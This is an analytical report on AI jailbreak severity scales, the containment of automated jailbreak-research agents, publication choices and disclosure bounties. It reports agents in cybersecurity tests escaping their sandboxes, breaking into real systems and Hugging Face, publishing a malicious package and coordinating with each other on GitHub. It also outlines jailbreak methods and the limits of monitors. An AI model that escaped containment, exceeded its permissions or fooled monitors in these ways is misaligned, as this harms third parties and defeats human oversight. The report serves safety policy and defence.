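| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
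| Ease of weaponization | How little human effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak may give expert hackers something they couldn't have produced themselves, but require so much experience with language models that few hackers could use it. That jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one useful answer from twenty still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

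Assessors add the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) include a CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and a CJS-0, a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials.

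Adding may look like a strange way to combine these scores, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing is harmless however easy it is to find. It makes more sense if the points work like logarithms. Suppose the expected harm H is roughly the product of the gain G, the breadth B, the ease W and the discoverability D. Then

log H = log G + log B + log W + log D,

so adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic doesn't give this formula, but it does call the scale logarithmic in spirit. The formula works only if a point stands for about the same factor on every axis, which would be hard to check.

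Capability gain needs a special rule because the product is zero when G is zero, and points on the other axes should not make up for that. Anthropic's draft accordingly stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

In other cases, assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

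The floor prevents a company from calculating an embarrassing level and then arguing for a lower one. It protects less than it seems to, because the company can still score the axes in its own favour. Capability gain matters most, since a zero there determines the result. It was also what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would presumably be a CJS-0, but an official who thought the same technique might expose Mythos-level abilities would score it very differently.

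### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a severe flaw in Log4j, logging software used in many Java programs, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model that month and getting it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned of a way into systems around the world whose owners didn't know they needed fixing.

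Jailbreaking a model today to find Log4Shell gives the attacker no capability gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is therefore a CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing.

This is the right answer for someone deciding what to fix first, because there is little reason to worry about a jailbreak that reveals information already easy to find elsewhere. But a jailbreak's level can then fall without anyone fixing it, so a level without a date is close to meaningless.

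The moving baseline also creates a collective problem. Suppose ten companies' models will all help with the same offensive task once jailbroken. If assessors judging each jailbreak count the other nine models as existing tools, each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero. Each company can correctly say that fixing its own model would achieve little, but fixing all ten would take the capability away from most attackers. A government therefore needs to know how dangerous the capability is in total, as well as how much one jailbreak adds.

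Anthropic avoided the worst version of this problem in June because it found that other models could identify the flaws without any jailbreak. The draft would be clearer if it required assessors to count only what other models can do without a jailbreak.

### What faster searches do to discoverability

If research agents shorten the search for a jailbreak, its discoverability rises even though the technique hasn't changed. This follows from Anthropic's definition of discoverability, although the company doesn't draw the conclusion. A technique that takes specialists months to find scores zero. If an agent could find the same technique over a weekend, it should score much higher, and the higher total might move the jailbreak up a level.

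Boundary Point Jailbreaking is a useful test case because it took people months to design and weeks to reproduce. CNAS credits the method with starting a new era of easier jailbreak discovery, which seems premature for something so hard to copy. But the hard part is the kind of research that automated loops do, so a low discoverability score could quickly go out of date.

Secrecy would also offer less protection. A technique gets a lower severity score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which is reasonable when nobody else is likely to find it. Research agents make independent discovery more likely, particularly when many people run similar agents from the same published starting material. In *Claudini*, two agents from different companies separately arrived at the same basic idea.

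There is little evidence yet that this is happening to well-defended hosted models. *Claudini*'s agents needed gradients, and AutoRISE's stored messages rarely worked on GPT-5.2. The effect probably matters already for downloadable models and classifiers, where nobody can ban the attacker.

Better agents can also lower the score. If a freely available agent can find software flaws without a jailbreak, a jailbroken model adds less to what attackers can do, so its capability gain falls. The same progress could therefore raise one axis and lower another, leaving the total unchanged. Publishing the four scores along with the level would make such changes visible.

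Assessors could measure discoverability instead of guessing it. They could give a research agent the public literature, realistic access to the target and a fixed budget, run it ten times without telling it about the technique, and count the runs in which it finds the technique. If the agent found it in none of the runs in January and four in June, the score should go up. The result would depend on the agent and the budget, so assessors would have to report both with the score.

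### Companies that grade their own models

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale will have a credibility problem if the companies whose models it rates maintain it. Anthropic has an interest in giving any jailbreak of its own model a low severity level, especially now that a high one might cost it weeks of sales.

Amazon's position is even more complicated. It is a major investor in Anthropic, reported the June finding, and is helping to draft the scale. It also sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service and welcomed the model's return in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

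Resilient Cyber favours moving the work to an independent body and suggests OWASP, a security organisation with a draft scoring system for AI flaws called AIVSS. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division are also represented among the founders, so the companies would still have a say, alongside government agencies, banks and universities.

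CNAS wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then rate its severity. This would have been useful in June, when the central question was what other models could do. But the government isn't a neutral judge of Anthropic either, since Axios describes the directive as part of a long-running battle between the administration and the company.

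Outsiders should be able to check the capability gain, whoever does the grading. Anthropic made a start by naming the eight or more models it compared with Fable 5. If assessors also gave trusted reviewers the test cases and results, a company would find it much harder to defend an undeserved score of zero.

### What one score leaves out

People have used CVSS long enough to learn the problems with severity scores. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity works no better than fixing them in random order. The score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system matters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and uses a decision procedure that considers more context.

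The same limits apply to jailbreaks. A technique that is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot could be a disaster in an agent that controls the shop's servers. Anthropic's scale rates the two alike because it covers the model and not the system around it. Organisations that deploy models could adjust the level for their own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber expects most won't bother, as most didn't with CVSS.

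Unlike CNAS's rival scheme, the draft also has no separate axis for how long a jailbreak keeps working. CNAS's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting help is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single reply from one that holds over a conversation or a long task by an agent. CNAS notes that UK AISI's testers got a jailbreak of Fable 5 working for single replies within hours, but needed days to extend it to longer work by agents. Anthropic's scale could reflect that difference only indirectly, as a greater capability gain or greater ease of weaponization.

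### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, and parts of it would fit other fields badly. Breadth is a sensible measure of danger when attackers need many skills or want to hit many targets, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may need only one skill. Few jailbreaks could be more dangerous than one that reliably produced complete, correct instructions for a single pathogen, even though it would be very narrow. Assessors could use their discretion to raise its level, but a scale for biological weapons would need different axes so that its most serious case didn't depend on discretion.

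*Jailbreak Evaluation*, by 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, describes a jailbreak score from 0 to 10 that covers many subjects. The score combines how well the tactic works across subjects (30%), how dangerous the output is (30%), the share of companies whose models are vulnerable (25%) and the share of models that are vulnerable (15%).

The two schemes can rate the same tactic very differently. A tactic that worked on every company's models and in every subject, but never produced anything dangerous, would score 7 out of 10 on 0DIN's formula and CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. A tactic that produced the most dangerous output possible, but only in one subject and on one model out of ten, from one company out of five, would score less than 4 on 0DIN's formula if it got no credit for flexibility. Finding that other companies' models behave the same way raises a 0DIN score and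 may lower a CJS level.

Neither scheme is necessarily mistaken. 0DIN ranks tactics, and a tactic that works everywhere is valuable to a bounty programme. Anthropic tries to estimate how much worse off the world is because of one jailbreak. A reader who sees only "7 out of 10" or "CJS-0" can't tell that the scores measure different things.

### Use since July

In late November, Anthropic's published version of the scale was still labelled an early draft, and no other developer appears to have published a rating that uses it. Anthropic has referred to the scale in at least two system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The July card for Claude Opus 5 restates the four axes and reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for that model or Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports the same for that model.

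Neither card gives a CJS level for any finding from its jailbreak testing. Ruling out critical jailbreaks does not rule out high ones, so readers would learn more from a list of findings with their levels.

Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. The testers had a working exploit by the end of four of the sessions, though never with Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic expects less capable models to achieve comparable results unaided, which would make the capability gain close to zero. In June, by contrast, it had run the other models to check.

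Anthropic now lets any user of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, a task that Fable 5's classifiers often blocked at launch. So much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June would probably no longer require a jailbreak.

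## What to contain and what to publish

A research loop that searches for jailbreaks lets an agent run code for many hours and, if the search succeeds, produces a set of working attacks. The people running it have to stop the agent from affecting anything outside the experiment and afterwards decide how much of the result to publish.

### What the agent needs to reach

The agents in *Claudini* had unrestricted permissions on a shared computing cluster, where GPT-5.5 came across another agent's work. In a different run, Opus 4.6 found a published attack method online and downloaded a second model to use with it, although the team hadn't asked it to look for methods. A human researcher might well have done the same, but an agent that can download anything from the internet can usually send data out too.

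Most loops need much less. An agent attacking a downloaded model needs the model's files, some processors and a connection to the service that runs the agent. If the target is a hosted model, the agent also needs a connection to that model. Blocking everything else causes the researchers little inconvenience beyond having to prepare the files in advance.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, three organisations found that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems on the internet. The agents had permission to run code and hours to pursue a single goal, conditions similar to those in a research loop, although they weren't searching for jailbreaks.

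| Organisation | Internet access during the tests | How the agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Meant to be off | A configuration error had left the connection open |
| OpenAI | Off, except for a service that supplied software packages | They exploited an unknown flaw in that service |
| UK AISI | On, so that agents could download tools | They used the connection they had |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the configuration error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it used. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access and didn't limit where they could look. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Three models broke into the systems of three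 real organisations.

Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. By the end of the month it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

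The records had existed for months, so the failure was in how people used them. In general, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a company reviews a random 10% of its runs, the chance of including at least one of the six is

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%,

and with a 1% sample it is about 6%. Logs are essential for working out what happened, but spot checks are a poor way to discover something this rare.

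Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. Researchers reran parts of the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous.

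The September findings suggest that accurate instructions help with some models but can't be relied on for others. Such instructions might have been enough to prevent the incidents if the July explanation had been right. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But in a simulated test with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

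Closing an agent's internet connection may not be enough to contain it. OpenAI (2026) reports that its agents got out through the one service they could reach, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI responded with stricter infrastructure controls, accepting that these would slow its research.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access open. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

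### Containment in several layers

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations to follow a set of practices when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it follows the same practices itself.

By default, the test environment has no internet access beyond the connection to the model, and the access keys for that connection stay outside the environment. Testers check both restrictions before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

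The agent's instructions should specify which targets and actions are in scope. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as orders instead of descriptions. If someone has left the internet connection open, an order not to use it still applies, but a statement that there is no internet access is false, and the agent may treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution. UK AISI found that in some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's limits. Jailbreak research is especially prone to this problem because nobody knows in advance whether the agent can break the target. The agent therefore needs a way to report failure and stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

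Anthropic has built a live monitor that blocks an escape attempt before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This is a good reason to include some simple rules that don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing, such as a list of the only addresses it may contact.

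Someone also has to act on the alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. At UK AISI, staff ended every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because the tests themselves had no monitoring.

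It is sensible to stop a research loop first and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm is cheap. The two full AutoRISE runs cost $116 over about 15 hours, so losing an hour's work would cost less than $10. The *Claudini* team stopped a run, rewound it and carried on without much trouble.

A spending limit is a useful backstop because it ends a run even if no monitor notices anything wrong. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a tight limit might have cut some of them short. But a limit wouldn't prevent harm that happens quickly. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time.

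Poor containment can also make an attack public before anyone has decided whether to publish it. During UK AISI's tests, one agent posted messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

### Two decisions about publication

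The *Claudini* team released the evaluation code and all the attack methods its agents had discovered. Davies and colleagues were more cautious with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They told Anthropic and OpenAI first, then published the main idea but withheld the code, the attacks that had worked on the companies' systems, and some of the refinements that made the method efficient.

In its impact statement, *Claudini* argues that serious misuse is unlikely because the new methods aren't dramatically stronger than the old ones and need white-box access. It also defends open security research in general, on the grounds that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes them, publication helps people build defences, and secrecy helps only the attackers who would have found them anyway.

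Davies and colleagues also believe that publishing does more good than harm. They argue that their attack exploits something basic about classifiers, so everyone who relies on classifiers should know about it. They think the main idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar. Their results also point to a defence, batch-level monitoring.

They tested whether withholding the details would make a difference by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the method from the public paper. They concluded that a successful attack on a real system would still take substantial research. The impact statement doesn't say how many engineers took part or how far they got, but few teams seem to run such a test.

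The two teams agree on more than their decisions suggest, and much of the difference between those decisions comes from their targets. *Claudini*'s main targets were downloadable models, and neither OpenAI nor Meta could have repaired the copies that people already had. Anthropic and OpenAI had at least six weeks to change their hosted services before Davies and colleagues published. Still, advance notice from the *Claudini* team might have helped companies that use OpenAI's downloadable filter to protect a hosted model, and the paper's impact statement doesn't mention any.

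### The case for openness

The argument for publishing everything has three premises:

1. The flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them.
2. Attackers would find them anyway.
3. Defenders need the details.

The first premise is true, but it proves less than it seems to. *Claudini*'s best methods for exploiting flaws didn't exist until the agents wrote them, so releasing them gave attackers new tools, even though keeping them secret wouldn't have made any model safe.

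The second premise has good evidence behind it in *Claudini*'s case. The agents mostly recombined published methods, they ran on ordinary subscriptions, and two of them independently arrived at the same basic idea. Someone else with working versions of the earlier methods could probably have got similar results in a few days.

The evidence is weaker for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew of an earlier automated attack like it, and even reproducing it with help took weeks. Someone may have found it earlier and kept it secret, but Davies and colleagues offer no evidence of this. Even if attackers would have found the method eventually, a year's delay would have given defenders time to prepare.

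Whether the third premise holds depends on the defender. Any company can learn from the public paper that it should watch for large numbers of blocked requests, but it needs to run the attack to find out whether its monitoring works. Anthropic and OpenAI could do that because UK AISI helped them, and Anthropic shared early findings about possible defences in return. A small company with its own classifier may have no such relationship, and public code would help it a great deal. *Claudini*'s minimum bar for defences also makes little sense if most developers can't get the attacks.

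### The case for restraint

The argument for holding back also has three premises:

1. Automation lowers the cost of reusing an attack.
2. Nobody can patch some of the affected models.
3. A library of attack methods greatly helps the next agent.

Publishing working code for Boundary Point Jailbreaking would save an attacker most of the months of development. The attacker would then only have to spend about $330 on queries and find a way to get enough accounts.

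An attack on a downloadable model may keep working for as long as anyone uses the old copies, but this doesn't clearly favour secrecy. Delaying publication therefore achieves little unless users have a repaired version to switch to. In practice, researchers have to choose between publishing and never publishing, so the severity of the attack matters more than the length of the delay.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from *Claudini*, whose agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. They still had internet access in those runs and could have looked up the published papers, so collecting methods as working code, with their results, seems to help an agent more than having the papers online. The evidence is limited because the team tried this with only two agents and didn't tell them to search for earlier work. An agent with better instructions might have assembled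 much of the library itself.

This result raises a concern about *Claudini*, which released a library of this kind with the agents' own methods added. Its impact statement doesn't discuss the concern.

Releasing *Claudini*'s code still seems defensible given what was already public. It saved an attacker perhaps a few days of running agents, plus the work of reimplementing old methods, and the attacks don't work without a model's weights. Releasing the code for Boundary Point Jailbreaking would have saved months of expert work on an attack against services in use. The same comparison could lead to a different answer for *Claudini*'s successors. If a future loop found a strong attack on hosted models, the *Claudini* release wouldn't be enough to justify publishing that loop's code.

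### What a paper can report safely

To judge most claims about an attack, readers need to know how the researchers tested it, but they don't need working attack code. The details of the testing are of little use to an attacker, and both papers already report most of them.

| What to report | *Claudini* | Boundary Point Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The target's weights, although the agents developed some methods on other models | Only whether the system blocked a request |
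| Budget | About 100 experiments per run, with fixed computation per attack | 660,000 queries ($330) and 800,000 queries ($210) |
| Test design | 40 harmful queries and 50 prompt injection cases, all held out | Unseen biology questions, with a different set for each company |
| Baselines | 33 earlier methods, with tuned versions of 25 on the practice task | Random search and a simpler version of the method, on a test classifier |
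| Judge | A check of the target's output | A rubric of specific technical details |
| Attempts | One optimised attack per test case | An average, and the best of 50 |
| Selection of results | Best variant on the test queries for the filter | Main averages leave out empty replies |
| Who knew, and when | No advance notice mentioned in the impact statement | Both companies, at least six weeks before publication |
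| Whether a fix exists | Not covered in the impact statement | Both companies working on defences, with no complete fix |

A paper about a research loop should also report how often people intervened, what they changed and which results they excluded. *Claudini* does this by describing GPT-5.5's shortcut and the run the researchers had to rewind. Without those details, readers might credit the agent with decisions that people made.

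When researchers withhold their code, outsiders can't easily check the result. Davies and colleagues partly made up for this by having both companies reproduce the attack. The companies' confirmation is reasonably convincing, since neither had an obvious interest in showing that its safeguards had failed, but it doesn't help researchers who want to compare a new method with this one.

The full record of a research loop shows who proposed each idea, but it is harder to share because it may also contain hundreds of working attacks. Anthropic faced a similar problem with its incident transcripts, which could expose the affected organisations. It published one and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the others and to Anthropic staff. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. A jailbreak team could do this on a smaller scale by letting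 an outside researcher inspect the full logs and report whether they support the paper.

### What conferences require

Conferences want authors to make their work reproducible, which can conflict with withholding an attack. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, expects papers to include enough information for others to reproduce the results. It also tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Its handbook doesn't cover cases where full reproducibility would give readers a working attack on an unpatched system.

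NeurIPS reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee. The committee can't reject the paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS also requires authors to describe their use of agents when it is an important or unusual part of the method, which would cover any automated research loop.

USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, deals with the conflict more directly. Under one version of its rules, in secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, authors risked immediate rejection if they didn't share their code and data publicly and permanently. In its 2026 call for research materials, the conference accepted that ethical concerns might prevent authors from sharing some materials, such as exploits for unknown flaws, but it would still reject papers whose authors had no satisfactory reason for withholding materials.

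USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for its 2027 conference lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for keeping materials private. Authors must still publish anything they can safely make public, and they should give the private materials to reviewers if they can. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see those materials. This seems a good compromise, because experts can check the attack without the authors having to release it.

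The same conference has relaxed its ethics requirements. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that every 2026 submission had to include a page analysing how the research might affect different groups of people. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of each paper and may ask for more information if the discussion is inadequate.

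USENIX also lets authors delay publication. Papers from the first 2027 review round will go online after 14 January, but authors can ask USENIX to wait until the conference opens on 11 August. That could give a company almost seven more months to work on a defence. But the delay covers only the conference's copy, and authors may post the paper elsewhere at any time.

After publication, authors can offer controlled access to whatever they withheld. NeurIPS suggests this for high-risk models, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct, and the same approach could work for attack code. A team could publish its paper and evaluation code, then share the attacks with people who can show they are testing a defence. Someone would have to review the applications, and a single leak would end the arrangement. The effort would make little sense for methods another agent could rebuild in a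 few days, but it might be worthwhile for an attack that took experts months to develop.

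## How to report a jailbreak to those who can fix it

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it, and to the public after a fix or an agreed delay. It began in software security as a compromise between companies, which wanted time to repair their products, and researchers, who wanted to be sure that a company couldn't keep a finding secret forever.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has organised such disclosures since 1988. It receives reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, explain that the delay before publication was traditionally a few months, during which the finder could still warn others affected. They argue that people who find jailbreaks have nothing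 comparable. Both know the problem from experience, as Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A software company can often remove a flaw completely by correcting the code, but fixing a jailbreak usually just makes it work less often or on fewer models. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that when the bounty programme 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about on new Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. That is progress, although Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished, so the last figure is a minimum. When a fix is only partial, the reporter and the developer can't simply agree to publish once the flaw is gone.

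One technique may also work on several companies' models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that this makes it riskier to report a flaw publicly before everyone has fixed it. If a researcher publishes as soon as the first company has a fix, attackers can use the technique on the other companies' models.

The evidence may be dangerous too. Someone who has jailbroken a model on biological weapons has to show an expert enough of the reply to prove that it is accurate, and that report would also be useful to a terrorist. Some evidence, such as sexual images of children, is illegal even to possess. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave any guidance on such cases.

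### What the companies accept

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks that produce biological information. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July and turned its temporary contest into an ongoing private programme. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and gives participants free access to a model for testing.

| Channel | What it covers | Who can use it | Confidentiality | Top reward |
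|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement, but researchers coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic | None |
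| Anthropic's email address for model safety | Any jailbreak | Anyone | Unclear | None stated |

The non-disclosure agreements are broad. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may say that they took part, but need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Neither page gives an end date for these restrictions.

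Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' pages mention only biology. Neither bounty, then, seems to cover a jailbreak that works only on chemical weapons. This matters mainly for narrower findings, because a universal jailbreak would often work on the biological questions as well.

Anthropic's cyber programme is much more open than the biological bounty. Anthropic set it up on HackerOne, a platform for bug reports, after the government restricted Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing, and can tell other affected companies. They suspect that political pressure explains the difference. The timing makes that plausible, but biological answers may also justify more secrecy, because there is no equivalent of a software patch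 for a pathogen.

OpenAI has no equivalent. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, accepts prompt injections but excludes jailbreaks, with possible exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a maximum reward for conventional security flaws that is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

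Barton-Cooper and Gleave also claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction, which is too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its general bug bounty in May 2026 but gave an email address for reporting them, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has offered a form for universal biological jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic promised to contact successful submitters within seven days but mentioned no reward.

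A reporting address is useful only if somebody reads the messages. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but the only reply was automatic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

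### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google has explained more fully than the other companies why it leaves jailbreaks out of its bug bounty program. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, give three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. Finally, a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, which nobody could fix completely.

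Google wants people to report harmful content with the feedback buttons in its products, because these record the model version and the context its safety teams need (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*).

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weak for serious misuse, where the victims are people outside the conversation. Jailbreaks are hard to tell apart, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made this manageable by paying only for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a fixed set of questions. Even if the supply of jailbreaks is infinite, a company can benefit from hearing about a powerful one, since rapid response may let it block the whole class.

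The buttons Google prefers suit an ordinary user who gets one bad reply. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found no way to describe a method, no acknowledgement and no way to follow what happened next. A proper form could collect the same technical details, but Longpre and colleagues found that most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Developers said they also need to know the version and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product.

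Google otherwise lets researchers decide what to disclose, though it asks for reasonable notice and pays only if they allow time to fix the flaw. Brown and Jaycox write, "We buy bugs, not silence." This would be a good policy for jailbreaks, but Google doesn't accept them.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have a strong case for keeping details secret until they have fixed a jailbreak. If a working universal jailbreak were posted on social media, anyone could use it to collect dangerous information until the company blocked it. A bounty's test questions also need to stay secret, because they reveal which details the company considers most dangerous, and a participant who knew them in advance could prepare for them. Publishing how the classifiers work would also help other attackers.

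Some of these reasons remain after a fix. Other companies' models may still be vulnerable, and a small change to the technique may get past the fix. So there is a case for keeping the exact prompts secret even after the company has blocked them.

It is harder to justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to respond. Nobody could attack a model with that information. Keeping it secret protects the company's reputation but leaves governments and customers unable to tell which companies respond well.

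The agreements may also drive away the people the companies want to recruit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite online reactions to OpenAI's biological bounty, including one from a specialist who was interested but thought an agreement in this field was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many good researchers stay away, but they suggest that the companies are choosing from a smaller pool. Researchers who refuse to sign may post their jailbreaks publicly instead.

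### The case for legal protection

Looking for a jailbreak usually breaks a company's rules, because the researcher has to ask for forbidden content. The company could ban the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a proposal for legal and technical safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Stanford CRFM calls for testers who follow published rules to be exempt from liability.

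In its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its judgement, have researched and disclosed a flaw in good faith and followed the rules. But the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so someone who emails one can't be confident that the promise applies.

It is easier for companies to promise not to sue honest researchers than to avoid banning them. Batch-level monitoring will flag these researchers too, especially those who use an agent that sends thousands of queries, and their activity may look identical to a criminal's until they report what they found. Companies can avoid this by registering researchers in advance and giving them separate accounts for testing, as Anthropic does in its biological bounty, but anyone who isn't accepted still risks a ban.

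A company could reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions, such as requiring researchers to stop once they have proved the flaw and to keep no more harmful material than necessary. Anthropic already has similar conditions for ordinary software flaws.

### Four ways to improve reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to change their non-disclosure agreements and severity grading immediately. The agreements should keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements should also allow reports to governments and other affected companies. Each company should publish its severity rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

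They also ask for year-round bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic now have these for biology, but the larger gap is in bounty coverage for other kinds of harm.

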